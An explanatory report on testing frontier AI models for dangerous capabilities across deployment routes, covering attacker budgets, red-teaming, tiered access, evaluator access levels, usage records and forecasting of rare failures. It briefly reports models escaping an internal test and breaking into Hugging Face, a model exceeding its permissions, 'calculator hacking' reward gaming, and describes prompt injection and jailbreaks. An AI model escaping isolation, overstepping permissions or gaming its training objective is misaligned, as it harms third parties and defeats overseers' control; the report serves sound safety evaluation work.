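A fine-tuning service lets customers train a model further on the developer's servers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that customers could train the model on data related to dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often. The developer can still inspect the training data and monitor how customers use the resulting model, which it cannot do once customers have downloaded a model. An attacker would try to get past the inspection, so a test of this route should include training data that looks harmless.

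In the row on stolen weights, "the most dangerous version in storage" may be the helpful-only copy that the developer made for its own tests. A thief who took that copy wouldn't have to remove any refusals. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance distinguishes unauthorised access, such as breaking in and taking the weights, from unauthorised use, such as jailbreaking a model one is allowed to use. Red-teaming a finished product measures only resistance to unauthorised use. To test resistance to theft, the guidance suggests a separate exercise in which security specialists try to break into the company.

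A developer that plans to offer a model through seven routes does not necessarily need seven capability tests. It can start with the route that gives the model the best chance of succeeding at the test tasks, because a model that fails there will probably fail on the other routes too. It needs another test when one group of customers gets a version with extra training.

The right tools depend on the field. Appendix C of the guidance describes test environments that range from plain questions to a computer on which the model can run programs and reach other machines over a network. For biology, it suggests the specialist software that a human would use for the same work. But tools can also make a test overstate what users could do with the model. If people can reach a model only through a tutoring app, a test that connects it to laboratory software assumes access they don't have, unless they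 could run the software separately and paste in the results.

Tools can also expose a model to attackers other than the user. An agent that reads web pages or emails may come across malicious instructions that a stranger put there, an attack called prompt injection. The user is then the victim. The threat profile for a model with a browser should include people who can place text where the model will read it, even if they have no account.

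### How many attempts can the attacker afford?

A model that solves a task in 3% of single attempts will solve it at least once in 14% of five-attempt runs and 95% of hundred-attempt runs. The calculation is

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the chance of success in one attempt and n is the number of attempts. A developer that reports only the 3% makes the model look safe against someone who can easily try a hundred times.

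The attacker's budget limits the number of attempts, n. If an attempt costs $5, the lone researcher in Zhang's taxonomy, who has less than $1,000, can pay for almost 200 attempts. The taxonomy's criminal group, which has at least $50,000, can pay for at least 10,000. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average, the researcher has roughly an 18% chance of at least one success, and the group is almost certain to get one. The same test score therefore supports different conclusions about the two, even if they are equally skilled.

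The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. If 3% is an average over a hundred different tasks, the model may always solve three of them and never the other 97, in which case repeated attempts don't help the attacker. Testers should therefore repeat each task and report results for each one separately. Repetition also helps only if the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can see whether they have got into a machine, but a novice who asks for a laboratory procedure a hundred times may not know which of the answers, if any, would work.

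A model's failure in testing also proves less when attackers can try many times. If a model fails 100 times out of 100, its success rate could still be about 3% per attempt at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would probably succeed. To show that such an attacker has less than a 10% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 2,800 attempts without a success. Reading the failed attempts may be less work. If the model always goes wrong at the same early step, further attempts are unlikely to help, whereas a series of near misses suggests that they would.

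OpenAI uses a similar method to measure resistance to jailbreaks over several turns of conversation. For a budget of n attempts, Astra passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. An average per attempt would hide the effect of persistence. OpenAI does report an average for prompt injection, where the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have had a 98% chance of at least one success at the older rate, and would have a 19% chance at the newer one. Despite this large improvement, an attacker with 500 tries would still have a 65% chance.

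### When the attacker has more resources than the testers

Appendix 3.2 of the EU code requires testers to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers. Few testers can match those of a state programme. Practice 4.1 tells evaluators to account for this gap when they interpret a result, and Practice 4.2 suggests ways to narrow it during red-teaming. The developer first compares the red team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's. If the red team has less, the developer can give it deeper access to the model, add other resources, or divide a complex task into smaller ones.

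If the assumed attacker has six months but the red team has three weeks, the developer could split the attack into, say, five stages and give the team everything it needs to begin each one, so that it can test the whole attack in three weeks. If the team completes four stages and fails at one, the developer knows which stage stopped it and can consider whether another five months would be enough to complete that stage.

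Many tests replace the real task with a harmless substitute. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wants the substitute to be at least as easy as the real attack, counting any difficulty that the safeguards add. Failure at the substitute is then evidence that the real attack would fail too, which it would not be if the substitute were harder. This rule leads to more false alarms, since a team may succeed at the substitute when nobody could manage the real attack.

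The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends choosing red teams for their ability to succeed, with expertise in the field, independence from the developer and no conflicting incentives. The developer should define success in advance and reward it. It should also consider waiving its terms of service and legal liability, because a team that fears a lawsuit won't try everything a criminal would. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn, including information that may become public later, such as a method for getting round a filter.

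Under Practice 4.2, the team should also identify the lowest level of access at which it succeeds. A team might fail through the app and the API, then succeed after a day with the fine-tuning service. The developer could then release the app and the API but keep the fine-tuning service closed. If the team had succeeded using only the raw weights, the developer would know that the model can be dangerous, but not which forms of access it could safely offer.

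Some of the gap will remain, so the guidance suggests a margin of safety, as the EU code does, and advises developers to consider a larger one for risks that are more severe or less certain.

### One model under different safeguards

Developers now often release a capable model in tiers. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, from 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. The company's Glasswing programme gives vetted users access to capabilities that its public models might block, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. When two products share a model, one capability test can serve both, but they need different safeguard tests because their users face different obstacles.

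OpenAI's arrangement has become more complicated. Its GPT-5.6 models were at the company's High level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI said they could find flaws but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened systems by themselves. Astra reached the Critical level, and OpenAI limited access to its full cyber capabilities. On 5 November 2026, the company announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. International Business Times Australia reports that the model is a version of Astra and is also at the Critical level. Selected Daybreak Red customers got it first, and OpenAI plans to extend it to all approved customers of that tier over the following weeks.

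GPT-6 Cyber differs from Astra in ability as well as in safeguards. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Testing Astra, even with every safeguard off, would therefore underestimate the capability available to a Daybreak Red customer. On a test of exploiting specified flaws, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and International Business Times Australia notes that independent verification is limited.

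Cost figures for the same model help testers decide which attacker to assume. The Vanguard USA relays a report that OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux operating system covered 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per issue. A small criminal group could afford $1,300, and it might need only one flaw that fits its target. But it would first have to get access to the model, and it might have to pay for a long search to find that flaw.

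A test of a vetted tier should concentrate on how the wrong person might gain access. A criminal might steal a customer's login, for example. By default, OpenAI accepts programmatic requests only from approved networks, which should make a stolen login less useful. But a dishonest employee of an approved customer already works on an approved network, so the red team should play that person too. It can then test OpenAI's other safeguards, including monitoring specific to cyber tasks and a check that the model's behaviour matches the user's permissions.

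The model itself may also exceed its permissions while an honest customer is using it. International Business Times Australia reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. If ordinary use had the same rates, 10,000 runs would produce about seven violations, compared with about 550 for the predecessor. Daybreak has thousands of participants, so even the lower rate could mean regular incidents.

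OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly in a simulation built to resemble the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Vanguard USA. This may well have made the model safer, but as a result, good behaviour in that simulation is no longer strong evidence of how the model would behave in unfamiliar situations. For this reason, Practice 4.1 advises developers to keep training and test data separate and to measure any overlap.

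Tiered access has a drawback for defenders. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is strongest where open-weight models already do the task nearly as well as the restricted model. Where the restricted model is far ahead, the limits also keep attackers from an ability they could not get elsewhere. A developer could settle part of this dispute by running the same test on the public tier, the vetted tier and the best open-weight model after fine-tuning. If the open-weight model did as well as the vetted tier, the limits would be hindering defenders more than attackers.

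The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with a limited audience and gradually widening access. This gives the developer time to fix problems and defenders time to repair flaws. But little misuse in the first stage is weak evidence of how the public would use the model, because the developer chose first users it trusted.

### Models that anyone can download

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned versions performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High capability level in both fields. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These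 findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This is the right kind of test for a downloadable model because it includes the training that a determined attacker would do. But its conclusion rests on two comparisons that could mislead. If OpenAI had underestimated o3's dangerous capabilities, a result below o3 would be less reassuring. The comparison with other open-weight models shows only that this model is a small step beyond what people could already download, and a series of such steps can add up to a large increase in capability.

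The study also covered only the methods available at the time. New scaffolding could double a model's success rate a year after release, and the developer would be unable to recall the weights. Releasing a corrected version wouldn't help, because attackers could keep the old one. The safety margin for a downloadable model therefore has to cover improvements for as long as the model could still be useful to an attacker.

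The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests offering a model through an API first, to learn about its effects before releasing the weights. API access can reveal unexpected uses and safeguards that fail. But at that stage the developer still controls and monitors the model, and users cannot alter it freely. The worst-case test is still necessary afterwards, because months of API use without incident cannot show what the model would do after an attacker retrained it.

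### Use inside the company

Developers often use a model before anyone outside the company can, sometimes with more computing power and fewer restrictions than customers will have. A test for internal use has to account for malicious employees. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests logging what staff do with the model, limiting which staff can use it, or requiring several employees to access it together. A red team could take the role of an engineer with ordinary permissions and see how much dangerous help it gets from the model before anyone notices.

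The other danger inside the company is the model's own behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had reached real organisations. In both cases, the testers had assumed that the tests were isolated. A developer should try to break the isolation before a test begins, as it would with any other safeguard. It should also ask what the model could reach if the isolation failed, because that determines how much harm the test itself could do.

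OpenAI changed its internal rules after the break-in. Its framework requires safeguards for Astra even when only its own staff use it. The company encrypted stored copies of the model and tightened access to them. It monitors all use of Astra with tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. The model also had to pass tests of its behaviour and then go through a period of restricted use before more staff could run it as a coding agent. OpenAI paused work that did not yet meet these conditions.

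Some of the evidence for internal use came from a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks are a good basis for such a test because they include the tools and permissions the model will actually have. But the result only compares the two models, and Astra's rate could still be too high. OpenAI later added a warning to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

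### How much access do outside evaluators get?

A developer can specify the right attacker but give outside evaluators too little access to act as that attacker would. This happens, for example, if customers will be able to fine-tune a model but evaluators can only send it questions.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for evaluators. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

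| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions, see its reasoning, use helpful-only versions, switch filters on and off | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it on their own data, change how it picks its words, see the probability it gave to each word and how the filters responded | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal workings, choose what fine-tuning rewards, examine the filters directly | More than 20 business days |

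The levels also include information about the model, such as its standing instructions, its training data and the developer's own results. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for small updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for still larger jumps or when the decision to release depends on the result. They believe the EU code requires at least AL1, but they admit that the code is open to interpretation.

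AL1 is enough for a public app or an ordinary API, because evaluators can measure ability on the helpful-only version and then switch the filters back on. It is not enough for a fine-tuning service or a downloadable model, for which Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable. AL3 gives evaluators more access than most attackers could get through a product, though anyone who downloads a model can inspect and alter its internal workings. For a closed model, AL3 is mainly useful for finding abilities that questions alone miss, including ones that the model conceals.

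In practice, many evaluators have had less time than AL1 provides. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release got about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in a week a team can try known jailbreaks and existing benchmarks, but usually cannot design a new test, build scaffolding for the model or repeat a test that went wrong. A team that finds no danger in that time has tried only a small part of what an attacker with months could try. Charnock and colleagues are inconsistent about how much time AL1 allows. They say that evaluators at this level have too little time to repeat or design tests, yet they give them the same minimum of 20 business days as AL2.

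Evaluators who get no access before release can test only the public product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and request limits may keep evaluators from collecting enough data. People are also already using the model by the time testing starts, so any dangerous capability is discovered too late to prevent the first harm.

Developers have reasons to be cautious about granting access. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, and a leaked record of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. Detailed probabilities can also reveal trade secrets about how a company built its model. Charnock and colleagues answer that evaluators can work under confidentiality agreements, using accounts that expire and an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They therefore judge that leading developers could provide AL2 today. Developers have granted parts of it before,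 including fine-tuning and detailed probabilities, which supports that judgement. There is less evidence that AL3 is feasible, since no outside evaluator had tried such access on a closed model when the paper appeared.

A longer test also gives the developer more time to change the model, so after 20 business days the evaluators may have tested a version that differs from the one about to be released. The developer could give them the final version and delay release until they finish, or let them repeat their most important tests on it just before release. If it does neither, it should state in the system card which version they tested and what changed afterwards.

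## What can records of past use show about future users and uses?

A developer choosing users and tools for a test usually starts with some evidence, because people already use similar models. Records of that use show what most people ask for and in which product. They are much weaker evidence about dangerous requests, which may be too rare to appear in a sample and too hard to distinguish from other requests.

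### Predicting from a model already in use

Practice 1.1 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance recommends forecasting a planned model's dangerous abilities from proxy models, which are similarly capable models already in use. The developer picks the proxies, preferably ones that many people use and researchers have studied. It collects information on how often people misuse them, how useful they are for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards work. Then it estimates how the planned model will differ. The forecast is less certain if that difference is large or the evidence about the proxies is patchy.

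If an uncertain forecast includes a chance that the model will need stronger safeguards, the institute suggests testing more often during development and planning further safeguards.

Suppose a company's current coding assistant answers questions in a chat window, and its next one will run commands for hours. Usage records from the current assistant are a good guide to who will sign up for the next one, but they show little about how much work those users will hand over without watching. Records from a rival's coding agent would be more useful for that, but the company cannot read the rival's logs and must rely on what the rival publishes.

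The institute also suggests looking at less similar models. If a much weaker model already presents a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the stronger one. A lack of misuse of the weaker model doesn't show that the stronger one won't be misused, because attackers may have ignored the weaker model only because it wasn't useful to them.

Proxies can also help a developer interpret its test scores. Practice 4.1 recommends comparing controlled tests with real-world observations of the proxy. If the old model scored 40% on a test of writing fraudulent emails and criminals then used it heavily, a score of 45% for the new model is a warning, even if the developer had assumed a higher threshold. Under Practice 1.3, developers can document how their past predictions compared with what happened, which shows how much to trust their next prediction.

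### How Clio turns conversations into a list of uses

A developer with millions of conversations cannot have people read them all, and its users would object if it tried. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this problem, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. It works in five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes features such as the task the user wanted done. Software counts simpler features, such as the number of turns.
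2. The system converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and a standard algorithm groups the neighbours into clusters.
3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of narrow clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can colour by language or by how often the model refused.

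Clio can find uses that the developer never thought of, because nobody has to decide in advance which uses to look for. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it reproduced the true categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so at the same rate a billion would cost about $490,000.

To protect privacy, Anthropic instructs the models to omit private details from both kinds of summary. Another model then removes any cluster whose summary still contains private details, and the system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few.

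That last protection makes rare dangers harder to find. With a minimum of 50, a use has to make up at least 1 in 20,000 conversations to appear in the results from a sample of one million. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. It found a network of automated accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed that somebody was mass-producing spam. It also found accounts that resold access to Claude, and others that used an identical complex prompt to get sexual role-play. All three involve large volumes of similar text, which clustering is best at finding. A lone researcher asking varied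 questions about a pathogen would leave no such pattern.

Clio also exposed apparent errors in Anthropic's other safety classifiers. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged CVs, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Tamkin and colleagues judged the classifiers against another model's ratings, so some of these errors could be that model's mistakes.

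### What the newer Anthropic data add

Anthropic regularly publishes usage figures in its Economic Index. Earlier editions drew on a single week, such as 5 to 12 February 2026 for the March report, but in the June edition Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling conversations continuously. A single week can be unrepresentative because usage changes over time. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April as on an average day in May, and personal use rises from about 35% of chats on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. A developer that estimates rates of misuse from one quiet week could likewise get an unrepresentative figure.

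The June edition also classifies what each conversation produces. Explanations account for 17% of conversations, documents and reports for 15%, and guidance for 11%. These categories describe an output's form, not how dangerous it is, so instructions for a toxic chemical could count as an explanation or a document.

The figures on delegation are more useful to a tester. The median chat in which Claude produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a single human prompt. Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy as higher in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 types of output, and the gap persisted when the sessions compared used the same model. A tester who copied human involvement from chat logs would therefore build the wrong test for the agent.

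### What people use ChatGPT for

The largest comparable study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in September 2025. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal details, and a model then sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. By mid-2025, the shares were roughly as follows.

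| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring and how-to advice | 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 24% |
| Seeking information | 24% |
| Images and other media | 7% |
| Technical help, including programming and calculation | 5% |
| Self-expression, other and unclear | the remaining 11% |

The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Technical help fell from 12% to 5% over a similar period, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding agents. A use that declines in one product's logs may therefore have moved elsewhere, perhaps to a product with more powerful tools.

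The results also depend on which product researchers study. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but an earlier Anthropic study put it at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. The first figure covers all messages and the second only work-related conversations, though Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the gap to different kinds of users. A company that used ChatGPT data as a proxy for a model popular with programmers would badly underestimate how many of its users can write and run code.

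For dangerous-capability testing, the study's most important limitation is its exclusions. The sample omits users who opted out of having their messages used for training, people who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, and business and education plans. It also omits deleted conversations and all closed or banned accounts, so if OpenAI banned somebody for asking about nerve agents, that person's messages are not in the data. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of ordinary and economic use. But the study's list of topics is not evidence that dangerous requests are rare, because the people most likely to make them are missing and none of the 24 categories is for misuse.

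OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series called Signals, produced by largely the same team. The data are free to download (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*). They cover individual plans and break use down by region, age group and type of task. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that the balance between work and other use was still following past trends. Content creation and health-related documentation were among the fastest-growing tasks at work. Outsiders can use such figures to check whether a developer's picture of its ordinary users is out of date, but not to look for attackers.

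### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a developer avoids these exclusions, draws one million conversations at random from all its traffic, and finds no dangerous requests. The 3/*n* rule for years without an event applies here too, with *n* as the number of conversations sampled. The developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 per million conversations contain a dangerous request, because a higher share would have put at least one such conversation in the sample more than 95% of the time. A billion conversations could still include up to about 3,000 with dangerous requests.

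A popular service can reach a billion conversations quickly. ChatGPT's users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If the average conversation contained ten messages, the service would reach a billion conversations in about four days.

The true number could be zero, since 3,000 is an upper bound. It could also be higher than 3,000, because the calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every dangerous request. If they recognise half, the bound doubles to 6 per million. The bound also counts conversations, not people. Three thousand curious users who asked once would pose a very different threat from 30 determined users who asked a hundred times each, but both would produce 3,000 conversations.

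To lower the bound to 3 in a billion, the developer would need to check a billion conversations and find no dangerous ones. It would have to rely on software to check that many.

### Why detectors raise so many false alarms

Suppose that one conversation in a million is dangerous, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. That means it flags 90% of dangerous conversations and correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless ones. Applied to a billion conversations, it gives these results:

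| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | about 1,000,000 |
| Missed or correctly ignored | 100 | about 999,000,000 |

There are about 1,100 false alarms for each true one. If each flag took five minutes to check, the work would take more than 40 full-time reviewers a year.

The number of flags is also a poor measure of danger. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.100% to 0.101%, the detector would raise another 10,000 flags, more than ten times the number of dangerous conversations it had caught. A developer that saw flags rise by 1% after a launch could not tell whether attackers had arrived or more people were using the model to play Dungeons & Dragons.

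Reviewing a random sample of the flags works better. Among 10,000 flagged conversations, reviewers should find about nine dangerous ones, a count consistent with a true average anywhere from 4 to 17. After correcting for the 10% that the detector misses, the developer could estimate the rate at between roughly 0.5 and 1.9 per million, which is precise enough to be useful. However, this estimate assumes that the detector catches 90% of dangerous conversations, and developers have few real attacks on which to measure that share. They often have to use attacks that their own staff invented.

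The developer can also search only the conversations on a relevant topic. If one conversation in a thousand concerns laboratory biology, and those include all the dangerous requests, the same detector would raise about 1.1 false alarms for each true one. It would do worse if biology students' harmless questions resembled dangerous ones, and it would miss anyone who disguised a request as fiction or asked for help with "a cooking project".

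### Forecasting a failure that no test has produced

Conversation records help estimate how often people ask for something dangerous, but a developer also needs to know how often the model would provide it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this even when every answer in a test was harmless.

Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses almost every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call a request's chance of getting a harmful answer its elicitation probability. Two requests can both get no harmful answers in a test even if one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. The researchers measure the probability for each test request, either from the chances the model assigns to particular words or by repeating the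 request many times.

They then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory gives reasons to expect that among the riskiest requests, the score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests:

score of the riskiest request in n ≈ c + d × log n.

The researchers find c and d by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend the line to the larger number of requests expected after release. An invented example, in which the first two rows come from a test and the last two from extending the line, shows how quickly the risk can grow:

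| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer that sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But among 100,000 requests of the same kind, it should expect one to work about once in every 60 tries, and an attacker who found that request could repeat it until it worked.

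To test their method, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For the riskiest request, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, while their method did so 34% of the time.

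An average error of 50-fold is large, but the forecast can still show whether a risk is closer to one in a hundred or one in a billion. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any request would work more than half the time.

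They also applied the method to settings. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company gives a model when building a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how many would lead the model to choose answers that showed behaviour such as seeking power. The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. The model was answering artificial multiple-choice questions, so its behaviour in real products could differ. Still, a developer could use this approach to look for dangerous settings among thousands that it has no time to test one by one.

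The forecasts assume that future requests will resemble the test requests and that only their number will change, but real attackers learn from failure and change their approach. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase, and a service with billions of conversations may need forecasts across a much larger one. The developer also has to supply the number of attempts. The clean sample above leaves that number anywhere from zero to 3,000 in a billion conversations, and that uncertainty carries over into the forecast.

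### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI researchers tested a more direct way of using past conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including banned content and deceiving the user about tools. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic to see whether the earlier results had correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

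The analysis covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. On the types that OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts also covered, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. Suspicion of being in a test was about as rare in the replay as in real use, which makes the replayed model's behaviour more believable.

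But the replay did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. That assumption is the simplest form of prediction from a proxy, and it works well when little changes. The replay was more accurate than the assumption for 8 of the 11 types of misbehavior whose rates did change.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training objective that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. If the replay had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. People's requests to GPT-5.2 were therefore a good guide to their requests to GPT-5.4, at least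 for predicting these kinds of misbehaviour in a chat product.

That result supports using a recent model as a proxy for its close successor, but it is weaker evidence about a model with a new ability. If the old model always failed to break into servers, people may have stopped asking it to, leaving no such requests to replay. The study also excluded business, API and coding-agent traffic, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to use.

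Replay can miss rare events, as any sample can. The researchers aimed to detect new kinds of misaligned behaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of traffic, or 30 conversations per million. A danger that arises once in a million conversations is 30 times rarer than that threshold. A developer can use replay to set realistic conditions for ordinary users, but it still has to write the attacker's requests.

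### Who can see which evidence?

Developers, governments and outside evaluators have very different access to these records.

| Evidence | Who can see it | What it shows best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | Authorised staff at the developer; others see published totals | What people ask for, and in which product | Intentions, excluded accounts, what people do afterwards |
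| User surveys | Whoever runs them; others see published results | Jobs, reasons and attitudes | Anything people forget or hide |
| Public conversation datasets | Anyone | The wording of real requests | People who don't agree to share |
| Market data, such as visitor counts | Often anyone, sometimes only paying customers | How many people use a product | What they use it for |

Surveys can add facts that logs lack, but the answers need checking. Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey responses to samples of the same people's sessions. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, while management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers also use Claude for other things. A tester who inferred occupations from the logs would have missed most of the managers. In a later Anthropic study of scientists, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data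 Analysis*, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions, although the scientists ranked generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A tester therefore needs to know whether a survey asked what people consider important or what they use a model for. Surveys are nearly useless for studying misuse, since hardly anyone will admit to an interest in nerve agents.

Outsiders can do some of the developer's analysis with public datasets such as WildChat, which contains conversations that users of a third-party chatbot agreed to share for research. Williams and colleagues found that replaying WildChat conversations gave weaker predictions than replaying OpenAI's own logs, but still informative ones. However, WildChat's users are not typical. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat, and many attempts to test a model's limits in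 LMSYS, another public dataset. An evaluator who assumed LMSYS reflected ordinary use would overestimate how often people probe a model.

Market data mainly help developers estimate how many people might use a model. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude or Microsoft's Copilot in April 2025. If the same share of each service's visitors were dangerous, ChatGPT would also have more than ten times as many dangerous visitors. To judge whether the shares are the same, a developer needs other evidence, such as threat-intelligence reports on attackers it has caught.

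Even the developer's records have large gaps. Anthropic has agreed not to retain any data from some business customers, and it excludes those customers from Clio. A company that builds an app on an API may know its users much better than the model's developer does. Nobody has central logs for a model that people run on their own machines, so a developer planning an open-weight release would have to use its own chat or API records as a proxy. Those records come from people who were willing to use a model the developer could monitor, while a careful attacker would prefer to download the model and avoid monitoring.

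## How can a developer estimate how many users are dangerous and how much harm they could do?

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps someone who attempts a dangerous task, but not how many people will attempt it. To estimate the harm a release would add, a developer has to combine both figures with the harm each success would cause.

Practice 1.3 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance recommends that developers estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be for each threat profile. Developers would consider how many malicious actors may exist and their motivation, willingness and capacity. Developers would also consider existing obstacles, such as limits on access to physical materials, and how well prepared society is to defend itself.

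Appendix 1.3.3 of the European Commission's code includes similar factors in its list of possible sources of systemic risk. One item is the number of business users and end-users, and another is the balance between offence and defence, including the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Separating these items makes sense because a tutoring app might gain a million pupils without gaining any attackers.

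### The expected-harm formula

The simplest model multiplies four quantities:

expected extra harm per year = people with intent and access × attempts per person per year × rise in the chance of success × harm per success.

| Quantity | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with intent and access | Those who want to cause this harm and can use the model to try | User numbers, crime and terrorism records, reports on attackers already caught |
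| Attempts per person | Serious tries in a year, not questions put to the model | Case histories, police and security-industry data |
| Rise in the chance of success | The chance with the model minus the chance without it | Uplift trials, capability tests |
| Harm per success | Deaths, money lost or other damage | Past attacks, expert estimates |

Suppose a model has ten million users and one in a million, or ten people, has harmful intent. Each makes one attempt a year, and the model raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, a rise of 0.9 percentage points. That adds 10 × 1 × 0.009 = 0.09 successes a year, or about one every eleven years. If each success kills 100 people, the model adds nine expected deaths a year. Under the illustrative tolerance used earlier, one expected death a year, this risk would be acceptable only if each success killed no more than 11 people.

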